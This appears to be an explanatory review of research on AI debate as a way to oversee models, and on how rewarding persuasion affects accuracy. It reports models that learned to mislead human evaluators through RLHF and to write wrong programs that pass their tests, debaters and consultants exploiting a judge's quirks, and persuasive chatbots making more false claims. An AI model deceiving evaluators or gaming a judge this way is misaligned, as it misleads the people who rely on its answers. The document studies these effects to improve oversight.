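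In the example, the openings scored 0.8 and 0.5, so the target P is σ(7 × 0.3), or about 89%. The cross-entropy is lowest when training has multiplied the odds of writing the higher-scoring opening rather than the other by about 67. Ordinary preference training would set the target at 100% and keep increasing those odds, even if the judge had found the two openings almost equally convincing.

The researchers also tried rewards based on the logarithm of the judge's confidence and on the log-odds, the measure used in Radhakrishnan's experiment. A log-odds reward gives a debater slightly more credit for moving the judge from 90% to 99% than for moving it from 50% to 90%. After one round of training, models trained with these rewards won 41% and 42% of debates against a model rewarded with plain confidence, so the researchers chose plain confidence.

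### Large gains in skill, small gains in accuracy

The researchers tested the models on 433 questions from the hard part of the reading test, after removing any that overlapped with the training transcripts.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate before self-play training | 31% | 36% |
| Win rate after training | 67% | 50% or 52% |
| Change in judge accuracy | Up 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶) | No trend |
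| Change in words quoted | Up 96% | Down 70% (barely significant) |
| Correlation of win rates under two judges | 0.98 | 0.51 |

A debater's win rate here is its estimated chance of beating an average version of the model, drawn from different stages of training. A consultant's win rate is how often the judge accepted its answer. The paper reports the fully trained consultant's win rate as 50% in the results and 52% in the discussion, without explaining the difference. Either way, the consultant had become more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy had not improved.

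Judge accuracy rose by only four percentage points, a small gain compared with the improvement in debating skill. By the Elo formula, a rise in win rate from 31% to 67% is worth about 260 rating points. Judge accuracy in debate averaged 77%, and a gain of four percentage points around that level means the correct side's lead grew by only about 40 Elo points. The comparison is rough because Arnesen and colleagues decided each win from two debates with the sides swapped. Still, it suggests training improved the arguments for wrong answers almost as much as the arguments for right ones.

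The very low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gain on these questions, but it does not account for differences between training runs, because all the versions of the debater came from one final run. The researchers also trained a separate model for debates with one speech per side, and the judge was again more accurate with better debaters.

The judge's accuracy rose with the debaters' skill on both easy and hard questions (p < 10⁻⁴). The researchers classed a question as easy if the debater, before its self-play training, picked the correct answer as the one to defend, which it did 66% of the time. The judge was right in 82.5% of debates on easy questions and 65.7% of debates on hard ones.

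Khan and colleagues found that judges in consultancy became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, but here accuracy in consultancy averaged 68% and showed no trend. If accuracy was 68% both before and after training, the judge went from accepting 54% of correct consultants and 18% of wrong ones to accepting 68% and 32%. Both rates would have risen by 14 points, leaving accuracy unchanged.

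This supports the suspicion that an overly agreeable judge caused part of the earlier decline. But Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants were far more persuasive than these, and consultants at that level might still reduce the retrained judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge arguments from consultants for both answers, which closed most of the accuracy gap with debate but produced no upward trend.

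It is hard to tell why training helped here and not in Radhakrishnan's experiment. Llama 3 8B may have had more to learn, because it was a weaker model and quoted little at first. The two projects also used different training methods, and Radhakrishnan's judge was changing at the same time as the debaters. The number of speeches probably doesn't explain the difference, since the one-speech debates also improved.

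The debater's weakness also limits how much the result can show about supervising stronger systems. As in Khan and colleagues' study, its only advantage over the judge was access to the story. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger models might find ways to confuse a judge and drag debates out. They tested only reading comprehension, and debaters were assigned the answers they defended. The 2026 mathematics experiments, by Kenton and colleagues and in *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, used reinforcement learning and let the model propose its own answers.

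### Better arguments or one judge's tastes?

The debates may have become more useful because the debaters increasingly used quotations, which are the only part of a speech that software can check for the judge. But quoting more does not guarantee better evidence. In a debate about why a family was travelling through space, a fully trained debater quoted the grandfather grumbling about his vehicle as evidence that they were travelling to make money.

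The consultants, by contrast, seem to have used fewer quotations after training, though their use varied so much that the 70% drop was barely significant. They also became repetitive. In the fully trained consultant's second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in the first, despite an instruction to present something new. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations, yet the consultant became more convincing while apparently offering fewer of them.

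Arnesen and colleagues suggest that having an opponent discourages debaters from making bare assertions, because these look weaker beside a speech that supports its claims. A consultant trains without an opponent and so never faces that comparison.

A model could become more convincing by learning to argue well, which should also work on other judges, or by learning the quirks of the judge that rewards it. To find out which had happened, the researchers had a second judge, an unmodified GPT-4o, score the same models. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, so a version that did better with one judge almost always did better with the other. The consultants' correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the debaters learned arguments that also work on other judges, while some of what the consultants learned worked only on the original judge.

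Earlier experiments had shown both kinds of learning. In Perez and colleagues' study, evidence that convinced one model usually helped convince others, but every agent was most convincing to the judge it targeted. On RACE, people were less convinced by an agent that tried every sentence on the judge than by agents that learned to predict the same judge's reactions. The researchers suspected that trying every sentence sometimes turned up one that swayed the judge for reasons a person wouldn't accept. The stock phrase that Claude 2 learned in Radhakrishnan's early runs is another example of learning what works on one particular judge.

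The correlation of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. It concerns win rates, so it shows that both judges found the same debaters persuasive, not that both became more accurate. OpenAI made both judges, so they may share biases that a debater could exploit to win with both.

The low figure for consultants could also be due to an agreeable judge. GPT-4o was not retrained to be less agreeable, and if it accepted most consultants whatever they wrote, its verdicts would barely distinguish the better ones from the worse. A debate judge cannot agree with both sides because it has to pick one.

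*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) found a similar link between winning and accuracy without changing a model's weights. The researchers wrote sets of instructions for debaters. Over 20 generations, they kept the half that won most often and had a language model write new variations. In one run, instructions with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts on new questions (correlation 0.892). That run used only ten questions, and the researchers deliberately kept some bad instructions in the pool, which would tend to strengthen the correlation. In a run with 100 questions, instructions to argue rationally took an early lead, but instructions to deceive overtook them in the last two generations.

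## What happens to accuracy when a model is rewarded for changing minds on its own?

Methods that made chatbots better at changing people's political opinions usually made their claims less accurate, as Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* in December 2025. But the method closest to the debate experiments, choosing the most persuasive of several replies, lowered claim accuracy by only about two percentage points in two openly available models and had no detectable effect in commercial ones. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers told models to argue with facts and evidence.

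### Conversations about British politics

The researchers ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 participants in the UK. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 individuals. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model and then rated the statement again. The researchers chose a stance and instructed the model to win the person over to it. The person could object, but no second model argued the other side.

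Persuasion here means the difference in average final rating between people who talked to a persuasive model and a control group that did not. If the control group ends at 50 and the other group at 60, the effect is 10 percentage points. The conversations averaged nine minutes, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The 19 models ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. They argued about 707 issues, balanced between left and right. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from their messages, and the fact-checking model rated 81% of the claims accurate. The professional fact-checkers who validated this method saw messages from only one version of GPT-4o, so the ratings are less certain for other models.

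### Choosing the reply most likely to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive, which they call persuasion post-training. In one, they fine-tuned two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study.

The other method was best-of-N, in which a reward model selected the reply the person saw at each turn from 12 candidates, or 20 in the last study. The researchers had trained the reward model, starting from GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion.

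The main difference from the debate experiments is in the scoring. Khan and colleagues' scoring model was an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo that saw which quotations were verified. The reward model was trained on real people's changes of opinion, with no reward for accuracy. The winning reply went to someone who heard only one side, while the debate judges also read the opposing case.

The reward model added 2.3 percentage points to the Llama models' average effect of 7.3. The smaller model gained the most, rising from 5.9 points to 9.0, the 51% improvement the researchers highlight. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning alone produced no significant gain.

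Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, from a base of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models wrote more consistent replies, so the reward model had less to choose between. Khan and colleagues' best debaters also gained very little from extra drafts.

The model's persuasiveness also depended on its instructions. The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight prompts, and the most persuasive one told the model to present facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, a gain of 27%. Telling stories worked no better than the plain instruction. Appealing to the person's moral values did worse, as did "deep canvassing", or drawing out the person's views before arguing. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

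### More claims and more false ones

Persuasive models filled their conversations with information. Across the eight prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, with a wide 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99. By another calculation, differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75% among commercial models.

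Later experiments gave more direct evidence that volume matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with elite competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached.

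The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise significantly. This is weak evidence against the information theory, because the increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about half a point, too little for the experiment to detect.

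These tests varied how much the AI wrote and how fast, so they cannot show whether its persuasiveness depended on false claims. The 2025 study provides more evidence on accuracy. The table gives changes in percentage points. The rows for the information prompt compare it with the other seven prompts in the last study, and all but the first of those rows combine two of the paper's estimates.

| Change | Models | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
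|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model | Llama, both sizes | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Adding the reward model | Commercial, second study | −0.1 (not significant) | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Adding the reward model | Commercial, third study | +0.8 | −0.3 (not significant) |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Llama, both sizes | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Information prompt | GPT-4o, August 2024 | +1.8 | −5.1 |
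| Information prompt | GPT-4o, March 2025 | +3.6 | −16.2 |
| Information prompt | GPT-4.5 | +5.0 | −9.8 |
| Information prompt | Grok-3 | +2.8 | −28.4 |
| Newer version of the model | GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Ten times more training compute | Open models with identical chat training | +1.8 | +5.0 |

Only the first three rows show the effect of selecting replies for persuasiveness. In the Llama models, selection added about one claim per conversation and lowered accuracy slightly. In the commercial models, any loss of accuracy was too small to detect, but selection also had little effect on persuasion.

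The information prompt lowered accuracy far more. With it, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The prompt asked for facts and evidence, so a user might reasonably have expected it to improve accuracy. But this result shows the effect of instructions, and no reward was involved. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is even harder to interpret, because the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed in training.

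More training compute raised both persuasion and accuracy in models given the same chat training. But like the debate tournament, this comparison is between weak and strong models, so it does not show what happens when a particular model is rewarded for persuasion.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. They used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation overall contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A person in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore received roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with about 5 and 1 in an average conversation.

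### Do the false claims do the persuading?

False claims might help change people's minds, or they might just be a by-product of making more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation, but neither of their two tests is strong enough to settle the question.

In the first test, the larger Llama model received a version of the information prompt that told it to use made-up information. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.5 points. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, which could be chance (p = 0.157). However, the model hardly followed the instruction, since 73% of its claims were still accurate, so the test reveals little about how persuasive a model could be if it consistently made up its claims.

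The second test was a regression, which estimates how persuasion varied with the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones:

persuasion = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims).

Each extra accurate claim is associated with a change of b points, and each extra inaccurate claim with a change of b + c. In the last study, b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so an extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of 0.31 points and an extra inaccurate one with almost none. The estimate of c was negative in all four sets of conversations that the researchers analysed, and statistically significant in two.

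This regression compares averages for different models and prompts. Weak models make more mistakes, and they may also be unpersuasive for other reasons, such as clumsy writing. That could hide the effect of a well-chosen false claim from a capable model. A better test would give people arguments with the same number of claims and vary only how many were true.

The results for individual models also suggest that false claims did not cause most of the gain in persuasiveness. With the information prompt, Grok-3's accuracy fell nearly three times as much as GPT-4.5's, but its persuasiveness rose only about half as much.

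Rewarding a model for persuasion can make it less accurate, even if false claims have no persuasive advantage. The reward favours replies that contain many claims and doesn't penalise wrong ones. One plausible explanation for the drop in accuracy is that a model can correctly recall only so many relevant facts, and starts to guess when it has to produce more.

### Convincing readers who have the text

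A similar problem can arise on questions that, unlike political opinions, have known correct answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used the same reading test as the debate researchers, with two possible answers to each question. Their model, Llama 2 7B, chose its own answer and wrote an argument for it. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a reward model that predicted human approval.

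Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests for each one. They used this reward as a simple stand-in for human approval because they had noticed that people checking code usually wrote only a few simple tests.

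Thirty-five people then evaluated the models' answers to the reading questions. Unlike the judges in the hidden-text experiments, they could consult the passage, but they had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Ten students evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code.

| | Reading, reward based on Khan and colleagues' data | Reading, reward based on Chatbot Arena | Programming |
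|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved answers more often in all three experiments, but the models' answers barely improved. With the reward based on Khan and colleagues' data, evaluators did worse than chance. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount. If the programs' correctness had not changed, nearly all the extra errors would have come from accepting wrong programs.

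The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not simply become careless.

The untrained model's errors were often easy to spot because it invented evidence that made no sense or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but the evidence was more convincing and its arguments were consistent. The programming model learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Its programs also became harder to read, which made people rely on those tests even more.

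Better writing explains part of this, since a coherent argument for a wrong answer is harder to reject than an incoherent one. But if the writing improves and the answers don't, the evaluator's job still gets harder. Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. Those models became more accurate and, when they were wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem was rewarding approval rather than reinforcement learning itself.

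### Competing without answering a rival

Competing for an audience might make a persuader behave better. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested models that competed but never replied to each other. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, read two messages side by side and chose one.

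The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version, called text feedback, the models also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the two messages. GPT-4o then compared new messages with the original product description, biography or news article, and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the untrained one, so 50% means no improvement.

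| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged messages before | Flagged messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Accuracy got worse in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. In another, a model reported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

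Most of these changes are small in absolute terms. El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, where it rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

Winning and misleading also did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. The results show that training on an audience's preferences can make a model less truthful, but not that it must.

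The simulated audience was at least a rough guide to real people. When shown pairs of sales pitches by Llama, people preferred the trained model's version 56.2% of the time.

Giving the audience a choice between two messages did not protect accuracy in this experiment, perhaps because the audience had little reason to doubt either one. Unlike debaters, the two writers could not see each other's work, so neither could point out that the other had invented something.

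### Persuasion training with accuracy in the reward

Telling a model to be truthful seems to be a weak safeguard when the reward depends only on persuasion. A stronger one would put accuracy into the reward itself, for example by scoring each reply as

predicted change in opinion − λ × (number of false claims),

where λ sets the cost of a false claim. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor El and Zou did this. A reward of this kind would need a reliable fact-checker, and the model might learn to make claims that the fact-checker wrongly accepts. It might also learn to mislead people with true but selective claims, as some consultants did in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

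One of Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggests that a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations made the Llama models' claims 4.9 points more accurate, while the reward model made them 2.2 points less accurate. Models that combined both methods were at least as persuasive as those using the reward model alone, with persuasive effects of 9.1 points for the small version and 9.9 for the large one. If the two effects on accuracy add up, the combined models were also about 2.7 points more accurate than the original ones.

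This may be because most of the conversations available for fine-tuning came from GPT-4o, whose claims were more accurate than Llama's. The Llama models may have picked up some of GPT-4o's habits along with its style. That would be harder to do for the most capable models, which have no better model to imitate.

### Opinions, claims and verdicts

These results do not strictly contradict the debate experiments, because judges can become more accurate while the claims they hear become less accurate. That may have happened in the debates, since neither Khan and colleagues nor Arnesen and colleagues reported what share of all the debaters' claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues had no correct verdicts to check their participants' opinions against.

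The closest comparison is Wen and colleagues' study, which also measured whether people reached the right answer. Evaluators became less accurate as the model became more convincing. The AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment also became less accurate as consultants, who argued without an opponent, became more persuasive. But in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training consultants did not change the judge's accuracy.

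That still does not prove that an opponent makes the difference, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the text but little time, while the debate judges had only quotations. Wen and colleagues' model also chose its own answers, whereas the debaters and consultants defended assigned ones. A fair test has to keep the questions, the judge and the available evidence the same, and change only whether anyone argues back.

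## Is it the opponent that makes the difference?

An opponent helps the judge, mostly because the judge then hears a case for each answer. In the experiments that separate this effect from the effect of the debaters' replies to each other, the replies have added little.

An opponent could help by presenting evidence the first debater left out, letting the judge compare two cases side by side, rebutting false claims and, during training, making bluffing a losing strategy. Arnesen and colleagues came close to separating these effects by comparing debate with three kinds of consultancy, using the same questions and judge.

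### From one consultant to a debate

In single consultancy, one consultant writes two speeches for its assigned answer and the judge says how confident it is in that answer. Ensembled consultancy does this twice for each question, once for each answer, and averages the results. The judge never sees the two cases together. If the judge's confidence in answer A is p_A after reading A's consultant, and its confidence in answer B is p_B after reading B's consultant, the combined confidence in A is

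(p_A + 1 − p_B) / 2.

A therefore wins whenever p_A is larger than p_B. This corrects for a judge that agrees too easily. Suppose the judge is 80% confident in the right answer after hearing the consultant who argues for it, and 70% confident in the wrong answer after hearing the other consultant. In single consultancy it accepts both answers, so it is right half the time. In ensembled consultancy its combined confidence in the right answer is 55%, so it gets the question right.

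In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript and gives a single verdict. This lets the judge compare the cases directly, but neither consultant has seen the other's work. Debate is the only format in which a speaker can use a second speech to answer the opponent's first.

The table gives judge accuracy, averaged over versions of the models from different stages of training. A question again counts as easy if, before self-play training, the debater chose to defend the correct answer.

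| Format | What it adds | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for the other answer, judged separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases in one transcript | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Replies, and training against an opponent | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

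Judges are nine points more accurate with debate than with a single consultant, and seven of those points come from seeing both cases. On hard questions, debate is 3.7 points better than two consultants who don't respond to each other, but on easy questions it is hardly better.

Debate differs from double consultancy in two ways. Debaters can reply to each other, and they trained against an opponent, whereas all the consultants trained alone. To separate the effects of these differences, Arnesen and colleagues trained another set of models to give only one speech each. Without replies, a debate looks the same to the judge as a double consultancy, so only the models' training differs.

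At the start of training, the judge was equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From the halfway point on, it was more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant except against the final consultant. The judge was also as accurate after one-speech debates as after two-speech debates. This suggests that the debaters' advantage came from training against an opponent rather than from the replies, perhaps because such training discourages bare assertions.

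The replies may have added little because this small model was bad at replying. In the debate about the family travelling through space, each debater used its second speech to accuse the other of misinterpreting a character's words. A judge who can't read the story can hardly tell which accusation is fair.

### Longer debates

Even with strong debaters, AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds of debate. Khan and colleagues tested this in debates of up to six rounds between copies of GPT-4-Turbo using best-of-16 sampling. As a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo held steady. The researchers still used three rounds in their main experiments so that debaters could answer criticism.

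Khan and colleagues infer that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the rounds go on. They think the debater with the right answer could prevent this by finding better quotations. Longer transcripts are also harder to follow, especially for a weak judge, which could cancel any benefit from the replies.

Consultancy, by contrast, improved with more rounds. The judge could question the consultant between rounds, and Khan and colleagues suspect that this made the judge less inclined to agree. If so, the judge's questions partly substituted for an opponent.

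These results do not rule out the kind of refutation Irving and colleagues described in 2018. In their prime-counting example, each reply narrows the dispute until the judge can check what remains. The reading debates do not require this, and the judge has to weigh the whole transcript. Replies may also matter more to some judges than to others. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiment, letting the solver answer its critic helped only when the researchers had weakened the judge.

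### A critic that can agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tests a less adversarial kind of debate. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A second model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge, which can see the full problem and solution, decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic. Neither version forces a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

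The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. This combines two scores, one for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and one for how well it identifies wrong ones. Each is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

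For wrong solutions, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are justified, and recall is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves every solution scores only 37.5%.

The last column of the table shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, among a sample of its correct verdicts.

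| Problems | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Judge checked for itself, consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% to 98% |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% to 91% |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% to 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% to 31% |
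| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% to 53% |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy improved.

These gains in macro-F1 do not seem to come from judges merely becoming less approving. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges wrongly approved fewer solutions without wrongly rejecting noticeably more. Approving less often can raise macro-F1 even when a judge is guessing. If half the solutions are correct, a judge that approves 90% of them at random scores about 40%, while one that approves half at random scores 50%.

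Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings where debate made no difference, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. The critic was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so this alone was not enough to make debate help.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairings that did not benefit from a critic, judges checked less once one was added and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. But those pairings also had the less capable models, and with only five pairings the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of general ability.

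Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings that benefited, removing all the later speeches left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Using two consultants instead of one added more advocacy without a critic, and this did not close the gap with debate on the programming problems.

Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's. The critic seems to have helped by giving the judge a more accurate second opinion. This is useful, but it is weak evidence about the effect of rivalry, because the critic was free to agree and had not been trained to win. A critic rewarded for winning might give the judge a less honest opinion.

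### Does the critic need to be good at winning?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, tested the effect of a more persuasive critic. They used best-of-N to imitate training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was correct, answering only "yes" or "no", and its probability of answering "yes" was the solution's score.

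With all the texts written in advance, the researchers could calculate what any amount of selection would do. Suppose a model draws n solutions at random from the pool of 50, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. The solution ranked r, where 50 is the best, is chosen with probability

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ.

With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance. With n = 10, the top one has an 18% chance.

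For each solution, the same formula is first applied to the critic with the ranking reversed, so the critiques that lower the judge's score the most get more weight. The weighted average of the judge's scores measures how well the solution stands up to criticism. The formula then uses these averages to give each solution a probability of being selected, and answer accuracy is the total probability of the correct solutions. Rebuttals add another layer of the same weighting.

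Arcadia Alignment applied this to 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong but sometimes got right. They were programming tasks, grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. With no critic, selecting the programs the judge liked best produced programs that were more convincing but less often correct. A critic countered this over-fitting to the judge on the programming tasks and the proofs. Adding rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

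On programming and puzzles, critics and rebuttals helped more than giving the solver an equivalent amount of extra thinking, so the benefit was not just due to the extra text. On the proofs, the extra thinking helped more.

Making the critic more persuasive had no detectable effect on answer accuracy. This can happen if, for example, the judge first gives a wrong program a score of 0.9 and a correct one 0.8. Ordinary critiques lower the scores to 0.4 and 0.6, which already puts the correct program ahead. The most damaging critiques lower them to 0.1 and 0.5, which doesn't change which program wins.

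Arcadia Alignment's ordinary critic was also stronger than it sounds, because its score was an average over all 50 critiques. In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging over more critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging ones had little effect except on programming tasks with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging many critiques.

The researchers call the result on critic optimisation inconclusive. Small gains would have been hard to detect with so few questions, and heavier selection made the estimates noisier. Stronger critics did help on five of the ten programming tasks, mainly because they were better at finding an input that made the program fail.

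One of these tasks asked how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The solver's program used a guessed formula that fitted the sample case. The judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after a weak critique, but 0% after a stronger one. In the stronger critique, the critic tested the formula on a network with just a centre and two outer points, where it gives 6 moves, and said the true answer was 4.

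The formula is wrong for this network, and the critique is wrong too. Starting from the centre, it takes one move to reach an outer point, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other, for a total of 5. The judge reached the right verdict after reading a faulty calculation. A critic that wins with such claims could just as easily win against a correct program.

### A fixed critic during training

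Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that a fixed critic is good enough, but Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train along with the solver. In their preliminary runs, critics that didn't train with it gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

The most likely explanation is that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on the critic than best-of-N does. A solver trained on many questions can discover a trick that works on the judge in general and that a fixed critic never learns to expose. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks.

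The critics also had different advantages. Arcadia Alignment's critic was much stronger than the judge, and its score was an average over 50 critiques, while the judge in the debates that Kenton and colleagues describe read only one critique of each solution. If their fixed critics were also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, Elasky and colleagues' findings would predict no benefit from them. Nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other. One way would be to train the same solver twice by reinforcement learning with the same judge, once against a strong fixed critic and once against a critic that learns.

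When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two of the solver's attempts at the same problem during training, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw only one. Double consultancy had helped the judge in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, but there the consultants defended opposing answers, one of which was always right. Two attempts by the same solver may contain the same error, and neither includes a criticism of the other.

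### Two AI persuaders on a political question

An obvious next test would be to have two chatbots argue opposite sides of a political issue and see whether people who hear both end up with more accurate factual beliefs or the chatbots' effects cancel out. A search of the literature found no such study.

Most political experiments give each person only one persuader. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people in the chatbot groups talked to one that argued either for immigration or against the minimum wage. A study published in *Nature* in December 2025 used chatbots on both sides of the 2024 US presidential election, but each participant talked to only one of them. The Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards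 Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards Harris.

Chatbots had little effect on people who already supported the candidate the chatbot argued for. If the effects of two opposing chatbots simply added up, a Harris voter who heard both would still move towards Trump, and a Trump voter towards Harris, so these figures don't suggest that the chatbots would cancel each other out. Both groups would become more moderate, but not necessarily better informed. The effects might not simply add up, though, if each chatbot could point out the other's errors.

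Other researchers have staged two-sided political debates to find out who argues better. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) assesses how persuasively AI models and people argued in 192 debates about British politics, 144 of them between two models. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B face 20 experienced human debaters in 100 debates. Five people rated each debate, choosing a winner and scoring the debaters on 11 qualities. Ratings like these measure debating skill, but a skilled debater can still leave an audience with false beliefs.

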